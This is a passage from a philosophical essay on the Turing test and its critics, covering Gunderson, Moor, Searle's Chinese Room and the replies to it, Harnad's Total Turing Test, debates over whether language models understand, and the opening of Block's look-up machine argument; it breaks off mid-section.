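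Shannon and McCarthy held that such a machine "would surely" satisfy Turing's definition but would not fit our ordinary idea of thought. They gave no argument that it would not fit, and evidently thought none was needed. If their readers agree, the definition is wrong. Block developed the example much more fully in 1981.

Copeland finds a hint in the 1952 broadcast of how Turing might have replied. Newman remarked that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester machine analyse every variation of chess, if you didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years for the result. Turing answered that all the real technical difficulty lay in the time factor. He evidently knew about methods that work only on paper and was not much interested in them. But they were discussing a search through chess moves, and neither man said whether a machine that played this way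 would be thinking, so we can only guess what Turing would have said about a machine with a dictionary.

By then philosophers had another way of connecting mind and behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an "inner process" stands in need of "outward criteria". The remark is obscure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers one way of applying it to the test. On this reading, passing is a criterion if it guarantees a mind when combined with other true statements about the machine that do not themselves mention minds. A machine with an impossibly large dictionary is not a counterexample, because the other statements include facts about how much a machine can store. Nobody has listed the rest of these statements, so a defender of the criterion is assuming that the right facts hold for every machine that passes.

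### Stamping on toes

Keith Gunderson attacked the test in the journal *Mind* in 1964 with a parody (described in detail in Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000, *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*). He replaces the question "Can rocks imitate?" with a game. An interrogator puts a foot through a small opening in a wall and tries to tell a man from a woman on the other side by how each steps on the interrogator's toe. Gunderson then replaces the man with a box of rocks and an electric eye that drops a rock whenever a foot comes through. Gunderson argues that even if the interrogator is wrong as often as before, we should not conclude that rocks can imitate, only that someone can rig a box of rocks to replace a person in the toe-stepping game.

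Gunderson drew two lessons from examples like this. The first, close to what Mays had said, is that a result can come about in different ways, and "part of what things do is how they do it". The second is that thinking covers many activities, and playing the game is only one example. To illustrate this, he imagines a salesman who claims that a vacuum cleaner called the Swish 600 is all-purpose, and tries to prove it by sucking up some dust. When the customer asks about paper, straw and mud, the salesman is astonished, because sucking up dust is what the machine does. Gunderson also wrote a short dialogue, which *Turing Diagrams* (2014), a dissertation in comparative literature, uses as an epigraph. In it, Turing tells a philosopher that machines can think because they can play the imitation game. When the philosopher asks what else they can do, Turing does not understand the question.

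The strength of the parody depends on how much each game samples. A stamp on the toe can vary in force, timing and position, and even a generous allowance of ten noticeable degrees of each gives only a thousand kinds of stamp. More importantly, the interrogator can only put a foot through the hole, and no stamp is a wrong response, so the rigger has nothing to prepare for. In conversation, the interrogator can ask about almost anything, and a good reply depends on the question and on all the earlier replies. An interrogator who suspects that the witness can only talk about the weather can ask for a joke about a dentist, and then ask the witness to explain it to a child.

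This answers Gunderson's vacuum cleaner example. The customer complains that the salesman won't let anyone try paper or straw, but the interrogator can try nearly anything that can be put into words. John Stevenson made a similar reply in 1976, arguing that a machine good at the game must be able to do many things. Gunderson had expected this objection and suggested that even all those abilities together might be a narrow range. Stevenson doubted it, and he seems right. Conversation can cover arithmetic, planning, arguing, following a story and guessing what somebody else wants, which make up a good part of what people mean by thinking. It does leave out catching a ball and recognizing a face, and a five-minute chat leaves out working on a problem for a month.

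Gunderson's point about method still stands. He ended with John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The drill's success did not show that it had muscles, he wrote, but "it proved that muscles were not needed for digging railway tunnels". Similarly, a machine might show that good conversation doesn't require thought. But we know that the drill has no muscles because we know what muscles are and can look inside it. If we could do the same for thought, we would not need the test. Using the analogy against a machine that talks well therefore means assuming that the machine doesn't think, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

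### Moor's evidence

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test*, the American philosopher James Moor (1976) abandoned definitions and argued that the test is significant if we interpret it inductively. A pass then supports the conclusion that a machine thinks in the way that observations support any other conclusion about the world. We infer that other people think from the same kind of evidence, as Turing had said in his reply to Jefferson. A pass is enough to justify the same inference about a machine, although we might have to withdraw it. Moor also argued that a machine need not pass, since other things it does might show that it thinks.

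He gave two reasons for thinking the game is a good way to collect such evidence. First, it lets the interrogator test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity we would count as evidence of thought. The interrogator can't watch the witness cook, for example, but can ask what went wrong with a sauce. Second, the game encourages severe testing. A machine can't pass by being brilliant at one thing, however complicated, so a machine without thought has many chances to fail, which makes passing stronger evidence of thought.

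Moor then turned to critics such as Gunderson who say that we need to know how a machine works inside. He separated two claims that sound alike:

1. Facts about the inside of a machine might change our minds about whether it thinks.
2. We need facts about the inside of a machine before we can conclude that it thinks.

Moor accepted the first, as in the remote-control case, where a hidden person turns out to have given the answers. He rejected the second and thought critics were unlikely ever to establish it. Suppose you get a letter in your sister's handwriting, full of family news. You are entitled to conclude that she wrote it without first investigating every forger in the country, though you would change your mind if you later found out it was forged. He gave a similar answer to people who want to see more of a machine's behaviour than the game allows. More behaviour might change the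 verdict, but the verdict can be reasonable without it. Saygin and colleagues think his reply about inner workings succeeds.

The argument succeeds against anyone who says that an inspection is *always* necessary. But how much you need to check depends on what else you know. If the letter reached you during a forgery contest, the handwriting alone would not be enough. The imitation game is like a forgery contest, since the people who enter a machine want it to look human, and the machine is allowed to lie. If a machine passed without being designed to, that would be better evidence than an equally convincing pass by a machine built only to pass. Moor's view allows for this, but it means that the transcript of a game is never all the evidence.

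Moor's *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) repeats that the test is inductive and not an operational definition. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot objects that we learn almost nothing about intelligence from this except that success in the game indicates it, whereas Turing was interested in what intelligence is. This is a fair point about Turing but a weaker one against the test, because a test can be useful to people who have no theory of what it detects, as a smoke alarm is.

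### Two explanations of one machine

Some philosophers thought we could never have reason to credit a computer with thought, because we can always explain its output in another way. In 1971 Richard Purtill wrote that the game is a battle of wits between the interrogator and the programmer, since everything the computer types follows from a program that a person wrote, perhaps with some random elements. He promised to eat his computer library if anyone had a notion of the principles for building a machine that could play the game, which people now do. He also said that if human minds turned out to work mechanically too, it would follow that people do not think. Geoffrey Sampson replied in 1973 that thinking is by definition something people do, so finding out how they do it could not show that they don't.

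In a more careful reply to Moor in 1978, Douglas Stalker read Moor's argument as an inference to the best explanation. We say that other people think because this explains what they do better than anything else we know of. To extend the inference to a computer, Moor had to show that thinking best explains its success in the game, and he had not done so. Stalker offered a rival explanation based on the computer's physical structure, program and surroundings, with no mental terms. He thought this was the better theory for computers, and that the differences between computers and people allow us to go on explaining what people do by their thoughts.

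Moor replied the same year that the explanations need not compete. We can explain what a computer does by its physics, its electronic circuits, its program or an abstract description of its states, and all of these explanations can be true together. An explanation that mentions thinking could be one more, at a higher level. He thought it would probably be the easiest to understand, because the lower levels might involve thousands of instructions or millions of circuit changes.

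Moor is right that one explanation does not always rule out another. A kettle boils because the stove is hot, and also because fast-moving molecules in the stove jostle those in the kettle. If a lower-level explanation always ruled out a higher-level one, nobody would ever have thought anything, because brains have a physical explanation too. But some explanations do rule out others. If you find the wire lifting a table at a séance, you stop believing that a spirit raised it. Moor accepts a similar case, in which discovering that a machine is remotely controlled cancels the conclusion that it thinks. So whether a mechanical explanation competes with a mental one depends on the mechanism.

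Neither of them explained how to tell which mechanisms count as thinking, and this is the main point on which they disagree. A remote-controlled machine is easy to rule out, because somebody else deserves the credit for its answers. To many people, a machine that looks up stored replies seems no different, though nobody is operating it. If a program works out its replies in some complicated way of its own, it is not obvious what we should look for. Moor's point that it is simpler to describe the machine as thinking doesn't help him much, since it is also simpler to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, and few people believe that it does.

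### The evidence as odds

If a pass is evidence, we can write down how strong it is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | not intelligent)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the machine is intelligent, and the posterior odds are the odds of this after it has passed. P(pass | intelligent) is the probability that the machine would pass if it were intelligent, and P(pass | not intelligent) is the probability that it would pass if it were not. The ratio of these two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, and a ratio of 1 means that a pass is no evidence either way.

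If the likelihood ratio were 50, for example, a pass would raise a prior probability of 1% (odds of 1:99) to about 34% (50:99). It would raise a prior probability of 50% (even odds) to about 98% (50:1).

The ratio can vary just as much. The table assumes that an intelligent machine would pass half the time, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Chance that an unintelligent machine passes | Ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
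|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 1% | 50 | 34% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Intelligent machines that fail because they won't lie lower P(pass | intelligent), but a pass is still strong evidence as long as unintelligent machines pass much more rarely. P(pass | unintelligent) matters more. The strength of the evidence depends on P(pass | intelligent) divided by P(pass | unintelligent), and the first of these can't exceed 1. If an unintelligent machine has a 25% chance of passing, the ratio is at most 4, so someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the machine was intelligent should raise that to no more than about 4% after a pass. An unintelligent machine's chance of passing depends largely on the conditions of the game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the test greatly underspecified because Turing did not say how success under any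 given conditions should change our confidence. It also suggests asking judges for probabilities instead of verdicts, since a judge who is 55% sure gives less information than one who is 95% sure.

Intuition still comes in through the prior, among other places. Nobody has a record of how many machines of a given kind have turned out to be intelligent, so people start from how likely it seems to them. Mays's dictionary definition, taken strictly, sets the prior at zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so someone who holds that view can't learn anything about the question from any test, which is a good reason not to hold it. Turing's remark that people generalize from the few crude machines they know is an argument that their priors are too low.

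Intuition also affects estimates of P(pass | not intelligent), the probability that an unintelligent machine would pass the test. Nobody can measure this probability without an agreed way to tell which of the machines that pass are unintelligent, so people rely on whether it seems possible to converse that well without thinking. Turing's imagined examination of a sonnet-writing machine makes this seem very unlikely. Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary of stored replies makes it seem easy in principle, but doesn't raise the probability for machines that anyone can build. Gunderson's rocks are meant to make us suspect that there are other tricks we have not thought of, and how much weight that suspicion deserves is largely a matter of judgement.

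### Passing by luck

In 1994 the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that a mindless machine might pass by luck. A machine typing at random would have a negligible chance, but even in a fairly long game with fairly expert players, it might not be all that unlikely that a poor machine happens to get the questions it can handle. This is a good objection to treating one game as decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that Moor may have done this, because he wrote as if a rigorous test were a single event that a machine either passes or fails. Shieber points out that losing a single game also shows little, because if two people played, the interrogator would still have to pick one of them as the machine.

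Playing more games removes the difficulty. Imagine a mindless machine that fools a skilled interrogator in one game out of ten, and an intelligent machine that skilled interrogators can't tell from a person, so that it wins half its games. A single win is five times as likely from the intelligent machine as from the mindless one, so someone who thought there was a 1% chance that they were dealing with the intelligent machine should raise that to about 5%. Ten wins in twenty games are about 27,000 times as likely from the intelligent machine, and the same person should then be more than 99% sure that it is not the mindless one. The calculation assumes that the games are independent, so the interrogators have to be different people who think of their own questions. If somebody later finds a line of questioning that exposes the machine every time, the same method will count those losses as evidence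 against it.

But the calculation compares only two machines, and it works because we stipulated that the mindless one is bad at the game. Playing more games gives a more accurate estimate of a machine's win rate, but can't show whether something mindless could win as often. Mays's man with the pin might well pick one Derby winner. With twenty horses per race, his chance of picking five in a row is about one in three million, so if he did, we would stop attributing it to luck. We still might not call him a good judge of horses, because somebody could be fixing the races.

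## Searle's Chinese Room and the replies to it, from 1980

The American philosopher John Searle believed that something could converse as well as a person without understanding a word. He directed his argument at a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could make inferences like this because it had a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

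He tested strong AI by imagining that he did the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. To him it is just squiggles.
2. He receives another batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those he already has. The rules identify each symbol by its shape alone.
3. He receives more symbols, and more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
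4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the original batch a script, the next a story and the last one questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write such good ones, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

People also hand Searle stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. A reader outside finds both sets of answers equally good. Searle understands the English stories, but he thought it "quite obvious" that he understands nothing of the Chinese ones. He concluded that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories either, because it has nothing more than he has when he answers the Chinese questions. The English stories matter for the Turing test because they show that an interrogator could find two performances equally good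 when only one involves understanding.

Parts of Searle's idea were older. Turing's "paper machine" for chess was also a person following written rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

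### What the room is supposed to prove

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, laid the argument out as premises. He used "syntax" for the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols, and the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. When you think about the last election, your thought is about the election.
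3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. The man in it has all the syntax, but he still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) explains why it was clever of Searle to put himself in the machine's place. Ordinarily you can't check whether something else has a mind, because you would have to be that thing. But a program is the same whoever or whatever runs it, so if running it were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle could run it himself and report whether he understood. He would find that he didn't. He still couldn't say whether a particular computer understands Chinese, but he could say that the program is not what would make it understand.

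If Searle's argument works, it undermines the Turing test in two ways. Something could pass without understanding, so passing would not be logically sufficient for understanding. Better programming would not help either, because no program could produce understanding just by running. Searle's claim covers every possible program, so it is far more ambitious than an objection based on one contrived design, such as the look-up machine.

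Searle said plainly that he had not tried to prove that computers can't think. He held that brains are machines, and that something made of silicon might think too if it had the right physical powers. He also granted that it was logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. So his argument, even if sound, doesn't show that a particular computer that passed the Turing test would lack understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a related point in 2002. They accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that a program that passes must *necessarily* understand, but thought he had not refuted the claim that someone could write a program that understands.

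### The system and the man

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, though the man doesn't. He is only one part of the system, much as a processor is only one part of a computer, and the other parts include the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so neither would the system.

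That last step assumes that if a person lacks an ability, every part of the person lacks it too, which is not true in general. In Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, but most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve a tensor equation. David Cole and Ned Block argued that a man who memorized the rules would be more like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. We could then infer nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance.

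Searle anticipated this objection and replied that the two "subsystems" are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes only what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. The dispute is over whether anything else in his head knows more.

Cole imagined the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or describe Searle's breakfast. If the program controls a giant robot that destroys Tokyo, nobody should charge Searle with murder. Cole and others take this to support a *virtual mind*, a new mind that the running program creates, distinct from the man and the room, as a character in a video game is distinct from the console. The examples show that if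 anyone understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, but they don't show that anyone does, since a character in a novel can also have a height and a favourite breakfast.

Searle complained that the systems reply "begs the question by insisting without argument" that the system must understand. He was right about anyone who says the system understands simply because it passes the test, since the room challenges that inference. But Searle claimed a refutation, which requires showing that the system does *not* understand. His opponents only have to show that he hasn't ruled out understanding, and they have done that. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from the room, that we need to explain how a system can understand when the part that handles the symbols doesn't. That is a fair demand, and nobody has fully met it.

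*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives part of the answer. A Chinese speaker outside the room can ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, and no rule book can list infinitely many sums. So if the room passes, something in it must actually add, whether or not anyone in it knows this. Searle could accept this, since his desk adding machine also adds and he thought it understood nothing. But it makes the room harder to dismiss, because passing would require adding, drawing inferences and keeping track of who did what in a story, which is more than the token-swapping that "squiggle in, squoggle out" suggests.

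### Robots, water pipes and other minds

Another reply is that a computer's symbols would connect to things such as hamburgers, and not only to other symbols, if the computer were inside a robot with a television camera and arms that could hammer nails. Searle argued that people who make this reply have already conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

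The concession is real, and it also weakens the case for the Turing test. Anyone who thinks that understanding needs a body must either give up typed conversation as a guarantee of understanding or hold that nothing without a body could keep up such a conversation. Searle's answer to the rest of the reply is weaker, because it again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the robot doesn't either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and the world, and that one bad connection doesn't show that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so the theory behind this reply is unfinished.

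The *brain-simulator reply* supposes that a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Supporters of the reply argue that anyone who denies that this machine understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does. Searle answered by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, with a valve for each connection in the brain. The man looks up which taps to turn, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of nerve firings but not the brain's power to cause thoughts.

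In the original room Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing, but no one can report what it is like to be a waterworks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he now relies on our feeling that such things don't understand. He could fall back on the man who does all the "firings" in his imagination, but that brings back the difficulty about parts and wholes. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that do the same job. On Searle's view you would go on talking exactly as you do now, but at some stage you would stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept that result, but he carries most of the burden of argument on this reply because he must then explain what the chips lack. He said only that this was an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis.

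Searle also warned against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats this distinction as the core of his case. The distinction holds for storms, but some simulations are the real thing, as when one computer imitates another's multiplication. Searle would answer that a machine that types "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. That may be so, but his answer presupposes an account of what having an idea involves, and the rainstorm example doesn't supply one. The example persuades only people who already think that understanding is more like rain than like multiplication.

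The *other-minds reply* applies Turing's polite convention to understanding Chinese. Searle answered in one short paragraph that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. This is a good answer if the subject is what understanding consists in, but it doesn't answer Turing, because the Turing test is a proposal about how we can know.

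Searle was closer to Turing on that question than he sounds. He imagined a robot whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's over a wide range, and wrote that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Moor, who read the test as evidence, could have agreed. Searle added that we would withdraw the judgement as soon as we learned that the robot ran a formal program. But his argument shows only that a program is not enough for understanding, and he held that brains run programs too. Learning that the robot runs one therefore doesn't show that it has no mind. At most, it gives us another way of explaining the behaviour, as Stalker had argued against Moor two years earlier.

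### A plain truth or an intuition pump

Searle denied that his case rested on intuition or common sense. He wrote in 1990 that the third premise is a logical truth, and that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite runs into contradictions. If the shuffled symbols really did amount to Chinese thoughts, Searle could still treat them as chess moves, while someone at the window took them for stock-market predictions. Since the symbols fit any number of interpretations, he argued, they have no meaning of their own.

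This argument proves less than it appears to, because although any symbol can be called a chess move, it is much harder to read an hour of exchanges as sensible chess, with every reply a legal move. Reading the symbols as Chinese makes sense of every reply, and the people outside didn't have to invent a code to do it. This doesn't prove that the system means anything, since a printed book also has one good reading and understands nothing. But it removes the supposed contradiction, and with it the reason for calling the premise a logical truth.

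In the same issue of *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, accused Searle of assuming what he had to prove, because his third premise is almost the same as his conclusion. To show how such a premise can mislead, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland built a parallel argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
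3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

The Churchlands also illustrated their reply with a story. A critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. This ought to produce such waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that the waves can't be light. In fact the magnet does make waves of the same kind as light, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see them. The critic's reasoning would have sounded obvious because people didn't yet know what light was, and the Churchlands thought that we are equally ignorant about meaning.

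Searle replied that light is a physical effect with physical causes, whereas 0s and 1s have no causal powers. If his critics meant the physics of the hardware, the analogy would hold but wouldn't help strong AI, for which the hardware is irrelevant. A parody by the philosopher David Chalmers shows what is wrong with this. Recipes are made of syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't give you a cake. Like a printed recipe, a printed program does nothing, but a *running* program is a physical process, and strong AI is a claim about running programs.

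A better objection came from Harnad, who pointed out that slow electromagnetic waves are a kind of light even if we can't see them, and that nobody has found a reason to expect symbol handling to become thought at some particular speed or complexity. Maxwell had a testable theory, whereas proponents of strong AI had no comparable theory of meaning. The luminous room shows only that Searle's premise isn't self-evident, and the Churchlands never said that it proved the premise false. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese and, like him, denied that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, because they thought a machine's internal workings mattered.

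Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter objected to how the story influences its audience. While discussing the room with Hofstadter, Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that leads people to a conclusion through what they picture. Searle has readers picture a man with some slips of paper. But if the program needed a hundred billion elementary steps for each word of its reply, which is not many for a large language model, a man doing one step a second, day and night, would take about 3,200 years to produce a single word. Nor could any human being begin to memorize the rules, as Searle has the man do.

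Dennett also argued in 1987 that speed is part of intelligence, since a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it may well die. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood English.

The size of the program weakens one of the two intuitions behind Searle's story. The first, that the man understands no Chinese, is secure however large the rule book is. The second, that nothing else in the room understands Chinese either, rests on picturing paper and baskets, which badly misrepresents any program that could pass the test. Searle later replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who act as the cells of a network. Churchland and Churchland calculated that a reasonable copy of a brain would need at least 10<sup>14</sup>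 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a system, with its connections faithfully copied, probably would think. Few people have a reliable intuition about whether it would.

The best-known figures on how people judge the room come from Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. That total is for the whole survey, not for the question on the room. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the options as "doesn't understand or understands". According to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, 67% said that the room doesn't understand and 18% that it does. Many respondents had presumably known the arguments for years, so these are not fresh reactions, and the question doesn't separate a feeling about the case from a considered verdict on the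 debate. Still, the 18% count against calling it obvious that the room doesn't understand. Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual-mind theory empirically, with negative results. If such a test relies on what the operator reports, it can't detect a mind that the operator has no access to.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

Harnad thought that Searle had beaten the typed test, and he proposed a harder one that covered more than exchanging messages. In his Total Turing Test, a robot must recognize, pick up, use and describe objects, and do everything else that people can do in the world of objects and other people, and its behavior must be indistinguishable from a person's. Turing had hidden the machine's body to prevent prejudice, but Harnad thought this was no longer necessary for audiences who had grown fond of the robots in *Star Wars*.

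Harnad used the example of seeing to explain why Searle's argument doesn't work against this test. A robot that acts as if it sees must have sensors that turn light into something else, such as electrical signals or symbols. To show from the inside that the robot doesn't see, Searle has to do everything it does and still not see. If he works only with the sensors' output, he leaves out part of the robot, so his failure to see proves nothing. Harnad said that in this case the systems reply would be "perfectly correct". If Searle also does the sensors' work by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

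The argument blocks Searle's proof, but the robot may still see nothing. The light sensor on an automatic door also turns light into signals, and hardly anybody thinks that the door sees. Harnad hoped that sensing would turn out to be part of the whole system, leaving no separate symbol handler for Searle to impersonate. He also doubted that anything could pass even the typed test without such grounding, and found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" on hearsay alone. Language models, which learned to talk mainly from text, have since beaten human witnesses in short Turing tests. These tests don't show that the models could keep up a conversation indefinitely, but learning from text has produced much better conversation than he expected.

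Harnad conceded that no test of this kind guarantees a mind, not even one that compared the robot with us down to the last molecule. Physicists infer quarks because their theory fails without them, but he argued that all the evidence we could ever collect about minds fits equally well with a body that behaves exactly as if it had a mind and has none. He even said that he had no evidence that anyone else has a mind. Taken literally, this would undermine his own proposal, since a harder test is no improvement if neither test supplies any evidence. He preferred the Total Turing Test because the more a model has to do, the fewer ways there are of doing it. That is a reason to prefer it only if passing is some evidence of a mind. It is better to read him as conceding that certainty is out of reach, and to treat the robot's extra tasks as lowering the chance that something mindless would pass.

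### Language models in the room

Searle's rule book resembled the programs of the 1970s, whose rules people wrote by hand. Someone working through a language model by hand would multiply and add billions of numbers fixed by training on text, rather than follow rules for answering one symbol with another. The result would be a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the person would still learn no Chinese. Searle said in 1990 that his argument also applied to brain-like networks, because one man working step by step can do any calculation that a network does all at once. By that reasoning, it applies to language models too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether these models understand what they write.

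The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of language models, imagined a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, shut in a library full of Thai books. According to *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), the lesson is that this person could never work out what the words mean, having nothing in the world to connect them with. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) classes the library as a reformulation of Searle's room, but Searle asked whether running a program is enough for understanding, while Bender asks whether text is enough to learn meaning from. Someone could think text is enough and still agree with Searle that running a program is not.

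There is now evidence on Bender's question beyond her thought experiment about the library. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports several lines of work which suggest that networks trained only to predict can develop internal representations that systematically track features of the world. It adds that the sceptical argument depends on the assumption that words get their meaning by referring to things outside language. On a rival theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which are exactly what a model learns.

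*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) answers that models obviously have systematic relations among their representations, but that these don't amount to human meaning. It argues that human concepts are grounded in our senses, our movements and the norms of a community, and that the people who use a model supply the meaning of its output. This may be right, but it differs from Searle's argument. He held that manipulating symbols could never produce meaning, even in a machine with a camera and arms. The newer objection is that the models' symbols lack the right connections and history, so it might not apply to a machine whose symbols had them.

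Other recent critics rely on intentions or norms. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, goes further and argues that even consciousness would not make a model mean anything by its words, using the example of copying out hieroglyphs. That example counts against Searle's later tendency to tie understanding closely to consciousness, as does the Chinese Room itself, since the man in the room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese.

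At the other extreme, the Nonzero newsletter article *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines" Searle's argument, though it grants that his conclusion might still be true. "Fatally" is too strong, since nothing researchers find inside a model could show that running a program is *sufficient* for understanding. But their findings do make the argument less persuasive, because nobody can be as confident that a language model contains only symbols and rules for swapping them as Searle's readers could be about the room.

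Asking a language model whether it understands can't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT replied that it understood English words. When asked about Searle, it said that his argument did apply to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People write both kinds of thing on the subject, so a model trained on their writing could produce either reply whether or not it understood anything. Likewise, if someone passed the man in Searle's room a note in Chinese asking whether he understood Chinese, a good rule book would have him answer yes, even though he doesn't.

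## Block's look-up machine and the argument from size, from 1981

Searle argued that no program is enough for understanding. The American philosopher Ned Block made a narrower claim that has proved harder to answer. He thought that some programs might be intelligent, but that one program, which could converse as well as anybody, plainly would not be. Shannon and McCarthy had mentioned such a program in 1956, as a dictionary of answers. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) worked it out in detail and used it to defend psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. If he is right, a fully intelligent system and one with no intelligence at all could behave identically in every possible situation.

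Block's psychologism rules out certain kinds of processing, but it doesn't require an intelligent being to work as we do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds run on quite different principles from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

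Block began by strengthening the behaviourist position he meant to attack. Its crudest version defines a thing as intelligent if and only if it passes the test. This makes the test infallible, so it would be absurd to ask whether a machine had failed only because a fuse blew. A better version defines intelligence as a disposition to pass. A single failure or a lucky pass is then only evidence about whether a machine has that disposition.

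The test's result also depends on the judge. A sharp judge might recognize an intelligent machine by its machinelike style, and a gullible one might accept a simple chatbot, but whether a machine thinks surely doesn't depend on who judges it. Block therefore dropped the judge and let the behaviourist appeal to "sensible" replies instead. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he accepted the word for the sake of argument.

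Defining intelligence as a disposition also had problems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and an intelligent machine might similarly hide its intelligence because it believed that showing it was unwise. Block replaced the disposition with a capacity, which a person keeps even when paralysed or unwilling to speak. In the improved version, intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody makes.

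Conversely to Putnam's example, a perfect actor could show every sign of pain and feel none. But it is hard to see how something without intelligence could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, because the pretence would itself seem to take intelligence. Block conceded that the usual objections to behaviourism do not answer this point. The same intuition makes it silly to say that Pietro is only faking his fluent Italian. Block's machine is meant to be a counterexample, a perfect pretender that has no intelligence.

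### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The machine takes an hour-long test, and its programmers prepare it like this:

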